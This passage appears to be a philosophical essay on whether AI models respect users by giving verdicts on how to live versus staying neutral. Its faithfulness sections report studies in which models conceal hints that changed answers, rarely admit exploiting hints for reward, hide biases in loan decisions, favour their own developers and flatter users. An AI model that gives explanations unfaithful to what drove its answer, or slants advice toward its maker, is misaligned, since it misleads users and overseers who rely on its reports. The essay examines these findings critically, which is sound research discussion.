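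Kramer's objection to perfectionist states also fits an assistant that argues for value judgments. According to Tahzib (2019), in *Essays on Neutrality, Perfectionism, and Public Reason Liberalism*, Kramer compares these states to a village busybody who hands out homemade fudge to inspire her neighbours to live properly. Tahzib replies that the comparison begs the question against perfectionists who think states have a duty to improve their citizens' lives, because a state with that duty would be minding its own business. A state may have such a duty, but it is much harder to believe that an assistant acquires one towards a user who asks for a timetable.

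There are exceptions. Tsai notes that philosophers usually find it easier to justify interference when more is at stake or when the person's judgment is impaired. If the schedule left the man four hours a night for sleep, the assistant should mention it. A good human scheduler would do the same, and mentioning it wouldn't suggest that she thought little of his values.

### When refusing is the insult

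In the fourth case, the man asks whether it would be a good life and the assistant replies:

> That's a very personal question, so I won't give an opinion. It's important that you work this out for yourself.

Galley argues that keeping quiet can be as paternalistic as speaking, even though it looks modest. In his example, a professor called David is travelling to give a lecture on vaccine misinformation. He stops at a diner and gets talking to Rebecca, a pregnant waitress who plans to refuse all vaccines for her child because she thinks the government has falsified the science. David has the evidence ready for his lecture but doesn't share it with her, because he has decided that she can't weigh it properly and that arguing would be pointless.

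Galley thinks David treats Rebecca paternalistically because he distrusts her capacity to engage with his reasons, avoids trying to persuade her, and substitutes his own judgment of her competence for hers. Galley concludes that people have a prima facie duty not to forgo moral persuasion out of this kind of distrust. Tsai's examples also include silence, as when a woman doesn't tell her roommate that an abusive ex-boyfriend has called round, because she worries that the two will get back together.

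The refusal above resembles an example that Galley takes from Seana Shiffrin. A woman refuses to help a friend with a carpentry project because she thinks he relies on others too much and would benefit from learning to work alone. Shiffrin thinks this is paternalistic if the woman simply refuses, but not if she gives him her reason and persuades him to do the project himself. The assistant states its reason but doesn't give the man a chance to dispute it. He might answer that he has been thinking about this for six months and asked for an opinion because he is stuck.

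So this objection can count against refusing a verdict, just as Tsai's counts against volunteering one, but whether it does depends on why the assistant refuses. Galley accepts that people may choose not to persuade someone for reasons other than distrust. An assistant might decline because it knows too little about the man, or because it worries about swaying millions of people the same way. Neither reason implies that he can't handle an argument. It would help to tell him the real reason, since he may otherwise guess that the assistant thinks he is fragile.

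A developer might also have its assistant refuse all questions of this kind. Like a general law, this rule wouldn't single the man out, so he would have less reason to take it personally. But if the developer adopted it because it thought users were too easily swayed to be given an opinion, all of them would have some reason to complain.

Galley's duty doesn't require the assistant to comment on the gaming schedule. The man only asked for a timetable, and if the assistant says nothing about how he should live for that reason, it isn't treating him as unable to follow an argument.

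### Asking, timing and stopping

An invitation answers more of these objections than anything else the assistant can rely on. If the man asks for a verdict, the reasons aren't offered against his will. He also knows why the assistant is speaking, so he has much less cause to think it distrusts him.

Marshall's *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful* suggests why an invitation matters even more for deeply held beliefs. People often hold such beliefs largely for personal reasons, such as keeping their place in a community, and they or others may treat the belief as proof of their good judgment. Marshall argues that anyone who tries to change such a belief must either ignore these personal reasons, which is insensitive, raise them openly, which is uncivil, or work on them quietly, which is manipulative. Marshall focuses mainly on politics but extends the argument to some religious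 disputes, so it probably covers the would-be monk, whose faith also worried Nussbaum's side of the debate.

Marshall thinks that rational and fully informed consent can remove the disrespect, whereas other justifications would only outweigh it and might leave the persuader owing an apology. But consent covers only what the person has agreed to. If the would-be monk asks whether he has thought enough about leaving his friends, he hasn't asked for a critique of his belief in God. Similarly, an invitation to give an opinion today doesn't cover a reminder next week.

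Timing affects how much room people have to think for themselves. Peter chose the evening when Claire heard his case, whereas users choose when to open a conversation with an assistant. They may still want only part of an answer. If a user has a month to decide and has only just begun to think, the assistant can suggest one question to start with and offer to give its opinion later. If the user has to hand in their notice tomorrow, the assistant should give its opinion now.

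The assistant is also less intrusive when it is brief, since two good reasons leave the user more to work out for himself than a long list would. But if it gives no reasons, he can only accept or ignore its conclusion. It should say enough for him to see why it reached that conclusion, and he can ask for more.

An assistant that is willing to drop the subject shows the man that the decision is still his, but it should also let him answer its reasons. Galley describes a speaker who gives reasons and then says, in effect, "stop arguing and just think about what I've said". This speaker expects the listener to understand the reasons but gives him no chance to answer them. If the man asks about his schedule instead, the assistant should help with that.

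None of this fully makes up for the user not having asked. A short, polite comment on the gaming schedule is better than a lecture, but the man still has to read an unrequested opinion on his life. Unless something serious is at stake, the assistant should just make him a good schedule.

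## Whether the reasons an assistant gives are its own

The man's sister told him that gaming would leave him lonely, but she said so because she wanted a babysitter. An assistant can also, without anyone intending it, give him a good argument about friendship when something else settled its verdict, and he can't tell this from the reply. Anyone who accepts Galston's demand for true reasons therefore has to ask whether an assistant has true reasons and, if so, what they are.

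### Four kinds of transparency

An assistant that gives a verdict can be open about four things, or fail to be:

- Judgment: that it is making a value judgment.
- Reasons: what supports the judgment.
- Causes: whether those reasons produced the answer.
- Origins: who chose the values that the developer trained into it.

In the reasoned judgment from the inheritance example, the assistant openly presents its view as a judgment by saying "I think", and it gives close relationships and getting better at something as its reasons. But suppose the man had mentioned that his sister considers his plan a waste, and that the same assistant would have praised the plan if he had written that she liked it. Suppose also that the developer paid contractors to rate draft answers, and that most were ambitious people in their twenties who gave higher marks to answers in favour of effort. The reply mentions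 neither the sister nor the contractors, so he cannot learn the judgment's causes or origins from it.

He can check the judgment and the reasons by reading the reply. To discover the influence of his sister's opinion, he would have to run the conversation many times with and without it, and only the developer could tell him about the contractors. Readers aren't good at noticing such omissions either. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people who read a model's moral reasoning detect omissions less reliably than contradictions or made-up claims.

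### Tests of faithfulness

Faithfulness is how closely a model's stated reasoning matches what drives its output. Many models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and most experiments on faithfulness test that reasoning.

Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* describes the best-known experiment. Researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. Richard Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful chains tended to be longer than faithful ones, so a thorough explanation isn't necessarily honest. Training that rewarded correct answers made the models slightly more faithful, but the improvement soon levelled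 off. When training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. It used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. Faithfulness ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. When a hint played on a model's tendency to agree with people, as the sister's opinion might, the models mentioned it 53.9% of the time.

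A keyword search found that models acknowledged the hint in their thinking text about 87.5% of the time, but in their final answers only 28.6% of the time. Young suggests that they suppress what they have recognized. A more ordinary explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. In either case, a user who reads only the answer will usually miss the hint's influence. The percentages depend on the scoring, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

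Exam questions have little in common with questions about how to live. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions, which involve weighing considerations. They gave the models pairs of applications that differed in one feature, and looked for features that shifted the decisions but that the models cited in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

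Claude Sonnet 4, for example, approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. In one pair, it rejected one applicant, saying his debts were too high for his income, and approved the other, saying his creditworthiness outweighed the same debt-to-income ratio. Either explanation would look reasonable on its own.

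This result is more worrying for the reason-giving view than the exam results are. The stated reasons were relevant to the decision, and the hidden factor seems to have changed how much they counted. The assistant's verdict on gaming similarly depends on how much friendship counts, so an unmentioned detail could make friendship decisive for one user and minor for another. But the effect was small, so the applicants' finances probably still settled most of the decisions. Arcuschin and colleagues also warn that an uncited factor may be legitimate, and that confounders could explain the direction of a bias.

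*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that hint tests confuse unfaithful explanations with incomplete ones. The sister's opinion might have prompted the assistant to consider the people in the man's life, and considering them might have produced the verdict. Friendship would then be a real cause of the verdict, even though the reply doesn't mention the sister's opinion.

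To test this idea, researchers took chains of thought that had failed to mention a hint and applied other measures of faithfulness to them. One measure replaces the chain with three dots and checks whether the answer changes. Another makes the model unlearn individual steps of its reasoning. In some models, more than half of the chains that could be tested passed. The researchers also sampled many answers to each question. Within 16 attempts, Gemma 3 4B had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning a professor's suggestion at least once. The other two models stayed below 50%, and extra attempts hardly helped when the hint was in metadata or formatting.

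They are right that leaving something out doesn't make an explanation false. But a user normally sees one answer, so it doesn't help him that another attempt would have mentioned the hint. Respect depends on whether he would assess the advice differently if he knew what the explanation left out. The man probably wouldn't care that the word "streaming" made the assistant think of loneliness, but he would care that his sister's opinion had changed its verdict, because he already had her opinion and wanted another one.

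### Tests on moral questions

Experiments on moral questions have had mixed results. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave models 640 dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save and told them either to reason before deciding or to decide and then explain. On a scale where 1 means always saving the larger group, the models scored 0.79 when they reasoned first and 0.64 when they decided first.

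The order also affected the reasons. Reasons given before the decision were split almost evenly between duties and consequences, while those given after it leaned towards consequences and predicted the choices less well. Samway and colleagues suspect that the later explanations are given partly to meet an expectation that the model will explain itself, but say they can't establish causality. The reasoned judgment in the inheritance example opens with its verdict, so if the model wrote it without thinking first, its reasons deserve the same suspicion.

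*MoReBench* (2025) reports more encouraging results. It tested models on 30 cases for which experts had written arguments on both sides, giving each model an argument for or against its own choice. The results suggest that the content of the reasoning can change what a model chooses, and the paper calls chains of thought "moderately faithful" on moral questions.

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) put six classic dilemmas to 13 models and classified the answers by Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment to universal principles. Reasons and choices broadly matched, but some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, tended to give high-stage arguments for lower-stage choices. This is weak evidence of a mismatch, because other AI models did the scoring and Kohlberg's stages describe how people justify a choice, not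 which choice they make. For example, a man could appeal to principle whether he steals a drug to save his wife or refuses to.

They also found, more tellingly, that about 86% of the answers fell into the top two stages, compared with roughly 20% for people, and that this hardly varied between dilemmas. If a model uses lofty moral language about everything, we can learn little from that language about what led to its answer in a particular case.

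In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), four reasoning models often changed their verdicts about who was at fault when researchers asked the question differently, for instance by moving the instructions. Where the instructions appear has no bearing on who is at fault, so no sensible reason a model could give would explain the change.

### When a good argument isn't the cause

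A defender of reasoned judgments should therefore assume that the reasons an assistant gives are sometimes not why it reached its verdict. But an argument can still engage the person who hears it. A maths teacher may believe Pythagoras's theorem only because her own teacher told her it was true. If she shows her pupils a proof, they can still check every line, even though the proof isn't why she believes the theorem. If the man can check the argument about friendship in the same way, giving it to him respects his capacities, whatever caused the assistant to produce it.

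Arguments about how to live are rarely as easy to check as proofs. The man can count how many of his friends are colleagues, but it is much harder for him to check the "probably" in the assistant's verdict, which sums up how the assistant weighed everything. To the extent that he relies on that weighing, he needs to know whether the right things influenced it.

A hidden cause can also affect which arguments he hears. His sister will tell him about loneliness, but she won't mention that he has seemed happier since he started playing.

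An assistant can say "I think so because you'd lose touch with your friends" or "one reason against it is that you'd lose touch with your friends". The first makes a claim about why the assistant holds its view, which may be false even if the argument is good. An assistant that can't tell why it reached its verdict should use the second.

A reason can become someone's own even if it didn't lead her to her view. For example, a woman might give up meat because she dislikes the taste, and later come to accept the arguments about animal suffering. Those arguments are now among her true reasons if she would reconsider her diet on finding them wrong. Meeting Galston's demand seems to require no more than this.

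We can apply the same test to an assistant. If the man says that he plays every evening with four old friends, its verdict should soften. If it just finds a new objection each time he answers the last one, its stated reasons probably didn't produce the verdict. Softening doesn't prove that the reasons were its own, because an assistant may give way to any user who pushes back. So he could also try an irrelevant reply, such as that he has bought a new sofa, and see whether the verdict still softens. Few users will bother, but a developer could run thousands of such comparisons.

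### An undisclosed interest

The sister's advice was suspect because she had something to gain from it. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tests models for a similar bias by checking whether they play down controversies about the companies that created them.

The researchers collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and showed them to 21 models, three from each company. They used 25 prompts, such as asking whether a story was accurate or grounds for a boycott. Other models then scored each answer for how favourable its language and content were to the company, and for how completely it dealt with the story. The researchers preregistered the main analysis, which accounted for some models being more favourable in general and some stories being worse.

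The resulting partiality score runs from −1 to 1. A score of 1 would mean a company's models gave only favourable answers about their own company and only unfavourable ones about the others.

| Developer | Partiality | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| xAI | +0.148 | +0.135 to +0.161 |
| DeepSeek | +0.082 | +0.065 to +0.099 |
| Anthropic | +0.047 | +0.031 to +0.064 |
| OpenAI | +0.036 | +0.023 to +0.048 |
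| Alibaba | +0.004 | −0.015 to +0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to +0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to +0.002 |

The evidence of partiality is strong for the first four companies and absent for the other three. Adjusting for what the models' training data could have covered barely changed the results, and the judge models didn't favour their own creators. But there were only a few stories about DeepSeek and Alibaba. The newest models from the four partial companies also tended to be the least partial. That might be progress, or the newer models might be better at recognizing a test.

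A single answer would rarely reveal this partiality, which shows up when we compare many answers about different companies. In one prompt, a user asked Claude Opus 4.7 what to do about a customer's complaint that Anthropic took more than a month to fix a billing issue. Claude recommended keeping the subscription because the delay was a matter of service quality, not trust. The researchers picked this especially favourable answer as an illustration, but a sensible friend might have said the same.

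Finke and Casper can't say what caused it. A company might have trained its models to protect its reputation, or it might have produced the effect by accident, for instance by training them on employees' cheerful writing about their employer. The models might also have developed the tendency by themselves. The company resembles the sister most closely if it caused the slant on purpose, but users get slanted advice in every case.

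Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes told the user that Anthropic had made them, and in some cases added that the user should allow for this. None of the other models did. The man's sister owed him this kind of disclosure. Users could learn from it which way the answer might lean, but not how much to discount it, and both models still favoured Anthropic.

Developers usually have less at stake when someone asks how to live. There are exceptions, such as when the man asks whether to spend his evenings talking to the assistant or to his friends. A company's values can also pass to its models when no money is involved. Finke and Casper cite Buyl and colleagues, who found that differences in how models handle political topics partly match the ideology of their creators. Users can learn something about where an assistant's values come from by reading the rules that some developers publish,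 but they can't learn from those rules how well training instilled the values.

### Whether chatbots assert anything

So far we have assumed that an assistant is a speaker with reasons of its own. But when the assistant writes "I think it would probably be a poorer life", it isn't obvious that anyone has asserted this. Philosophers disagree about what assertion is, and the main accounts differ on whether chatbots can assert anything.

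On one account, asserting something means expressing a belief, so a system without beliefs can't do it. On another, it means taking responsibility for a claim, so others may ask you to defend it and blame you if it is false. An assistant can produce a defence when the man asks for one, but it has nothing to lose if its advice makes him miserable. On a looser account, the words need only have the function of informing people, so a chatbot could assert that a train leaves at nine. This account is harder to apply to a verdict on gaming, because a developer has nothing like a timetable to check it against.

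In *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025) argue that a language model that outputs "I think" isn't expressing the result of any thought. They say that by far the dominant view is that current models have no beliefs or desires. How much a system needs in order to have beliefs is disputed, though, and a model that reliably revised its verdicts when its reasons failed would have something that worked a bit like belief.

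The argument for giving reasons can partly avoid this dispute. Its third premise, that valid reasons engage a person's power to revise his views, is about the listener. An unsigned leaflet can change someone's mind with a good argument, even if he doesn't know whether its author believed it. But Galston's demand for true reasons can be met only by a speaker who has some. Stoljar's account of respect, on which the members of a committee consider each other's replies, also requires such a speaker.

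### The user's own dignity

Van der Rijt and colleagues also think that people can demean themselves by treating a chatbot as someone to exchange reasons with. Their argument has four steps:

1. Dignity is a standing that moral agents have in relation to one another. It entitles them to make demands of each other and requires them to take each other's demands seriously.
2. This recognition has to be mutual. Someone who grants such authority to a thing that can't recognize hers in return places herself below it.
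3. Current chatbots can't recognize anyone's authority, because they lack moral and rational attitudes.
4. So someone who treats a chatbot as an equal fails to respect herself.

They compare the user to the Roman senators in the legend of Incitatus, the horse that Caligula wanted to make consul. Having to heed the horse's "advice" would humiliate the senators, even though the horse can't insult anyone.

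They don't object to asking a chatbot for a weather forecast, but they do object to asking it to rearrange a working week without neglecting one's family, because this requires a judgment about what counts as neglect. They accept advice from a chatbot if it only reports impersonally how other people have dealt with a problem, like "a sort of life-FAQ". They object when it recommends something in its own name, because a real adviser recognizes the other person's standing and bears some responsibility for the advice.

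By this standard, the neutral reply is better than the reasoned judgment, which includes the words "I think". But the neutral reply isn't clearly acceptable either, because the assistant has to judge which considerations to mention and what to suggest the man think about.

The argument is weakest where it moves from considering a chatbot's reasons to granting it authority. The senators would have had to pretend that a horse had opinions, but the man can assess the argument in front of him without pretending anything. He can also reject it without explaining himself, which might be rude if a friend had spent an hour thinking about his future. The objection is stronger when a user feels he has to justify his plans to the assistant, or follows its advice to avoid disappointing it.

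Van der Rijt and colleagues accept that there may be less risk if a user treats a chatbot as a fancy way of retrieving information. They doubt that people can keep this up when chatbots seem so human, and they blame the design for tempting people to do otherwise. This is a good reason for an assistant not to claim feelings or a life story. It is a weaker reason to avoid "I think", because that phrase also marks a statement as a value judgment.

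### The developer as the speaker

People using a cash machine know that the instructions on the screen come from the bank. Van der Rijt and colleagues contrast this with chatbots, but the example also suggests a reply to them, which is that the developer may be the real speaker behind an assistant. The people who run the company are moral agents who chose the assistant's values, and they can answer criticism and take the blame. If they are the speakers, the user is exchanging reasons with people through a machine.

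This reply works best for general judgments. A developer can sincerely hold, and publicly defend, the view that close relationships matter in most people's lives. But nobody there has read the man's message or formed an opinion about his plan. The assistant may even write sentences that everyone at the company would reject, whereas a bank can approve every line on its screens. The developer is more like an employer whose staff give advice from a handbook. The employer is responsible for what they tell people, but hasn't said all of it itself. Unlike those staff, the assistant may have no view of its own, so it may be that nobody sincerely believes this particular man would have a poorer life.

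If the developer is the speaker, its reasons for choosing the assistant's values also matter. It may have trained the assistant to recommend friendship because it thinks friends are good for people, or because it found that users who got this advice were more likely to renew their subscriptions. In the second case, the man would be in much the same position as he was with his sister. Galston's demand would then apply mainly to the developer, which would have to disclose why it chose those values and any hidden influences its tests had found.

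The man also needs a way to answer the company. If he explains why his gaming friends matter to him, the assistant can change its verdict, but nobody at the company hears his argument. The company could partly make up for this by reading users' objections and changing its rules when the objections are good.

An assistant could be open about its own position by adding a few sentences:

> This is a value judgment, and my developer's choices in training probably influenced it. I can't check whether the reasons I've given produced my answer. They might still be good reasons, and you can judge whether they hold up in your case.

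This would be tedious in every reply, but useful when a user asks why he should trust a verdict or when the developer stands to gain from the verdict. It wouldn't replace testing, because an assistant that had learned to add these sentences might add them regardless of how it had reached its answer.

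## What a neutral assistant does and whether it respects users

An assistant that gives no verdict doesn't have to explain how it reached one. This is an advantage of the neutral reply, since the man with the inheritance can't easily check whether an assistant's stated reasons are the ones that led to its verdict. But an assistant can be neutral in several ways, and some would serve him much better than others.

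### Four ways to be neutral

When he asks whether gaming all day would be a good life, an assistant could try to be neutral by:

- refusing to give an answer
- listing what different people would say about his plan
- stating facts, such as what researchers have found about people who stop working early, without a verdict
- giving whichever answer people on each side would approve of equally.

Refusing to answer a value question treats every view alike and is hard to misread, but it teaches the user nothing and may insult them if it comes from doubt about their judgment. A list of arguments gives the user something to think about, but someone has to decide which arguments to include.

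Sticking to facts does not guarantee neutrality. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, points out that people can mislead while saying only true things, for instance by picking convenient examples or leaving out key facts. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, imagine a user asking what share of a budget should go to schools. If the assistant says that schools currently get 30%, the user may think it endorses that figure.

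### Why full neutrality is impossible

Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that no AI system can fully achieve it. They give several reasons:

- Neutrality itself favours certain values, such as tolerance and civility.
- There is no neutral point between left and right, because moderate views are political views too.
- Saying nothing helps whichever side is already stronger.
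- Nobody can confirm that an answer was neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and intentions are hard to see.
- Models learn from biased data and biased human raters, and because their output is partly random, a model that is neutral on average can still give a slanted answer.

Larmore could accept the first and third arguments, because his neutrality rests on a moral value and neutralists don't generally demand equal effects. So these arguments show that an assistant can't be neutral in its foundations or effects, but it can still withhold a verdict. The training argument is harder to answer, because an assistant that withholds its verdict still has to choose its words, and its training shapes that choice.

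Fisher and colleagues still aim for neutrality, quoting Raz's remark that it "can be a matter of degree." They suggest eight ways to approximate it and rate them for usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control.

| Applies to | Approximation | What it involves | Where it falls short |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One answer | Refusal | The assistant declines to answer | Usefulness, user control |
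| One answer | Avoidance | It says something related without answering | Clarity, user control |
| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable views | Safety, clarity |
| One answer | Output transparency | It labels a slanted answer as slanted | Safety, fairness |
| One system | Uniform neutrality | It gives much the same answer whoever is asking | User control |
| One system | Reflective neutrality | Each user gets a system that shares his leanings | Safety, fairness |
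| One system | System transparency | The developer describes the system's overall slant | Safety, fairness |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Different systems give varied answers | Safety, clarity |

Output transparency is close to the reasoned judgment, because in both the assistant takes a side and tells the user so. Fisher and colleagues therefore treat an openly labelled opinion as one way to approximate neutrality, though they don't rate it as fair. Reflective neutrality seems the least respectful option in the inheritance example. Keen gamers would get an assistant that approves of gaming, so the man would hear his own view repeated when he had asked for help testing it.

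### Maximum equal approval

Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes a test for an AI assistant's answers on controversial topics. As many people as possible on each side should agree that the answer fairly includes their view, and the percentage who agree should be the same on each side. The test doesn't require anyone to decide which facts are neutral. Stray calls it maximum equal approval and compares it to Wikipedia's policy of writing from a neutral point of view.

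Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) turn the idea into a procedure in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. Two sides give an answer the approval scores s₁ and s₂.

1. Discard an answer if another one would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The answers that remain form the Pareto frontier.
2. From these, choose the answer with the smallest gap between the sides, |s₁ − s₂|.

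Suppose the two sides of the gun control debate rate three answers. The first scores 0.9 with one side and 0.3 with the other, the second scores 0.7 with both, and the third scores 0.4 with both. Step 1 removes the third answer, even though it is perfectly balanced, because both sides prefer the second. The first survives step 1, but its scores differ by 0.6 while the second's are equal, so the second is chosen. A refusal could easily end up like the third answer, with both sides disliking it equally.

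Stray rejects the simpler goal of an assistant that never changes anyone's mind. A developer could train one by penalizing every shift in users' opinions, but it would resist good arguments as well as bad ones, and might hide evidence or lie to keep people's opinions from changing. He wants people to change their minds after seeing the best arguments on each side. His version of neutrality therefore has much in common with the argument for giving reasons.

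Stray's test also resembles the consensus formulation of state neutrality more than Larmore's. If enthusiastic gamers and charity volunteers both thought it fair to say that most people's lives go better with close friends, an assistant could say so and pass the test. Chan's moderate perfectionism relies on judgments of this kind. The test is harsher on people with unusual views, because Stray would include only significant positions, meaning those that many people hold or that affect many people. A hermit who sees no value in friendship would probably not count as a side.

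### What 7,434 Americans approved of

Stray and colleagues tested their definition on 20 US issues where people disagree about values, such as abortion, gun control and immigration. For each issue they chose a standard survey question to divide people into two sides. They also took ten questions from Reddit posts, ranging from strongly for to strongly against, and collected eight answers to each.

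Five of the eight were the ordinary answers of GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT 5.4 also wrote one answer for each side and a balanced one. The balanced answer had a short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence acknowledging trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. The 7,434 participants each rated four answers on different issues without knowing which model had written them. The scores below show how strongly they agreed with "I approve of this AI response", from 0 (strong disagreement) to 1 (strong agreement).

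| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues on which it came closest to maximum equal approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude, ordinary | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini, ordinary | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Grok, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Llama, ordinary | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| GPT, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
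| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |

All the ordinary answers except Grok's pleased liberals noticeably more than conservatives, and GPT's had the largest gap. Grok's average gap was small, but its answers pleased liberals more on abortion and conservatives more on deportation. Its answers were also rarely the best available, reaching the Pareto frontier on only 5% of issues, compared with 85% for the balanced answer.

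Each side liked its own side's answer best, but approval of the balanced answer was on average less than 10% lower. For the statement "This AI response is fair", the average drop was 2% or less. On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides.

The balanced answer did much worse on abortion, where it lost 26% of conservatives' approval. Stray and colleagues attribute drops like this to people objecting that the other side was included at all. One participant made the same complaint about school vouchers: "There are not two sides of this coin". Someone who thinks abortion kills a child may not see a paragraph for each side as neutral, because it treats the killing as open to debate.

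An earlier study seems to conflict with these results. *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, a Free Systems post by one of the study's authors, reports that Democrats preferred left-leaning answers to right-leaning ones and Republicans the reverse, but that both parties liked neutral answers most. The results may differ because the studies grouped people differently. Stray and colleagues sorted participants by their position on each issue, and found that many people hold a mix of liberal and conservative positions. A Republican who supports abortion rights might well prefer a neutral answer to one written for Republicans. The post's author also suspects that what people say they want differs from what they enjoy in the moment, when they may be drawn to a chatbot that agrees with them.

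None of this shows that people prefer a neutral reply to a reasoned judgment. Participants in the 2026 study didn't compare the one-sided answers with an answer that weighed both sides, reached a verdict and left the decision to the user. They were also rating answers to strangers' questions about policy, whereas the man asked about his own life. And people may like a reply that doesn't respect them, such as flattery, or dislike one that does, such as criticism that treats them as able to answer it.

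### The case for neutrality as respect

Stray bases the best case for a neutral assistant on the equal dignity of people, which doesn't require their views to be equally good: "People are not their ideas." He compares the assistant to a mediator who favours everyone equally. A mediator can think one party is wrong and still make sure that each hears the other's strongest case.

The neutral reply also gives people reasons, so Galston's idea that giving reasons shows respect supports it too. It may even engage the man's judgment more fully, because he has to weigh the reasons himself. In Tsai's example, Claire might have welcomed a similar list of reasons from her father if she had asked for one. Defenders of the reasoned judgment therefore have to explain what the verdict adds to the reasons.

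Neutralists can also point out that people who deeply disagree use the same assistants. If an assistant argued that abortion was wrong, millions of people who think otherwise would have to get help with their tax returns from something that had called one of their firmest convictions mistaken. Stray and colleagues think it is better to have some sources that people on every side trust than separate ones for each camp, though they don't think every AI should be neutral. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), which reports a survey of over 1,000 people, makes the related point that no single institution should define how an ideal AI behaves for everyone.

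This case is strong for political questions, but the man isn't in a dispute with anyone. A mediator stays out of a quarrel so that both parties will keep trusting her, but when a friend asks what she thinks of his retirement plans, there is no other side for her to be fair to.

A verdict adds a view on how much the considerations matter. If he has thought about his plan for six months, he probably knows games are fun and friends are important. He may be stuck on whether the loss of one outweighs the other, and a list doesn't help him decide that. He could reject a verdict and still learn from seeing how someone else weighed the two. But if he has only just started thinking about the question, the list may be more useful.

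### Judgments without a verdict

An assistant can also judge people unintentionally. In *What does AI consider praiseworthy?*, Peterson (2024) examined how models responded when users simply announced a plan. When a user said he was thinking of campaigning for Joe Biden, GPT-4o began its reply with "That's great!" When the candidate was Donald Trump, it called campaigning "a significant decision that can be both rewarding and challenging". Claude 3 Sonnet said in both cases that it had no personal opinion.

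These were only illustrations, and Peterson's main tests used six models chosen in June 2024, so they are weak evidence about current ones. The results are also a reason not to infer partisanship too quickly. Models seemed to prefer left-leaning news sources, but a source's trustworthiness explained their praise and criticism better than its politics did. Peterson also describes a trade-off on ethical questions, where the models' responses showed strong moral alignment but included a lot of praise and criticism of users. An assistant that never reacted would avoid judging anyone, but it would also say nothing about a cruel plan.

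Flattery remains a problem. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI updated GPT-6 for some ChatGPT users in October 2026 to make it less flattering. Suppose the man says he has decided to spend his days gaming, and the assistant replies, "That's a big decision," but it tells his neighbour, who plans to run a food bank, "What a wonderful idea!" Anyone who saw both replies could tell which life the assistant preferred, even though neither reply states a verdict.

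As with covert steering, the man may not notice the judgment, and he gets no reasons to assess. An assistant can avoid this by responding to both plans the same way, or by saying openly what it likes about the food bank.

The structure of a balanced answer can also imply value judgments. Someone has to decide that a question has two sides, choose the best argument for each, and decide which questions get this treatment. If an assistant gave two paragraphs on whether to live with a partner before marriage and one firm sentence on whether to have a second glass of wine, it would imply that only the first choice is open to debate.

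Another objection is that looking neutral can give an assistant authority it hasn't earned. Bertina and Shakeri (2026), in *Irresponsible Counselors*, argue that users feel they are consulting a neutral, understanding and non-judgmental counsellor, although nobody is clearly responsible for the advice. They add that people often can't judge the quality of such advice directly and so rely on signs such as fluent language and a confident tone. If the man believes he is reading a fair summary, he may check it less carefully than he would an opinion.

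Bertina and Shakeri work for an AI company and offer an argument, not new data. They cite an experiment in which people rated ChatGPT's answers to 50 dilemmas as more balanced and more helpful than those of newspaper advice columnists. The same people still preferred to take their own problems to a human, so the apparent balance didn't entirely persuade them. Reasoned judgments can also earn undeserved trust because they are fluent and confident. But the words "I think" at least let readers know they are getting an opinion. A list of considerations comes with no such warning, though a neutral assistant could add one by saying that it chose which considerations to include and may have missed some.

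### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI has changed its rules since the first Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave. *Introducing the Model Spec* listed "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the original defaults in 2024. By February 2025, according to *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the company wanted thoughtful answers to sensitive questions "without promoting any particular agenda". That is a better rule, for the reason Stray gives. A good argument can change a user's mind without the assistant having an agenda.

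OpenAI published the latest version of its AI model guidelines on 29 October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists the five values in them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Under the guidelines, models should help users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals. OpenAI accepts that its current models don't fully follow them.

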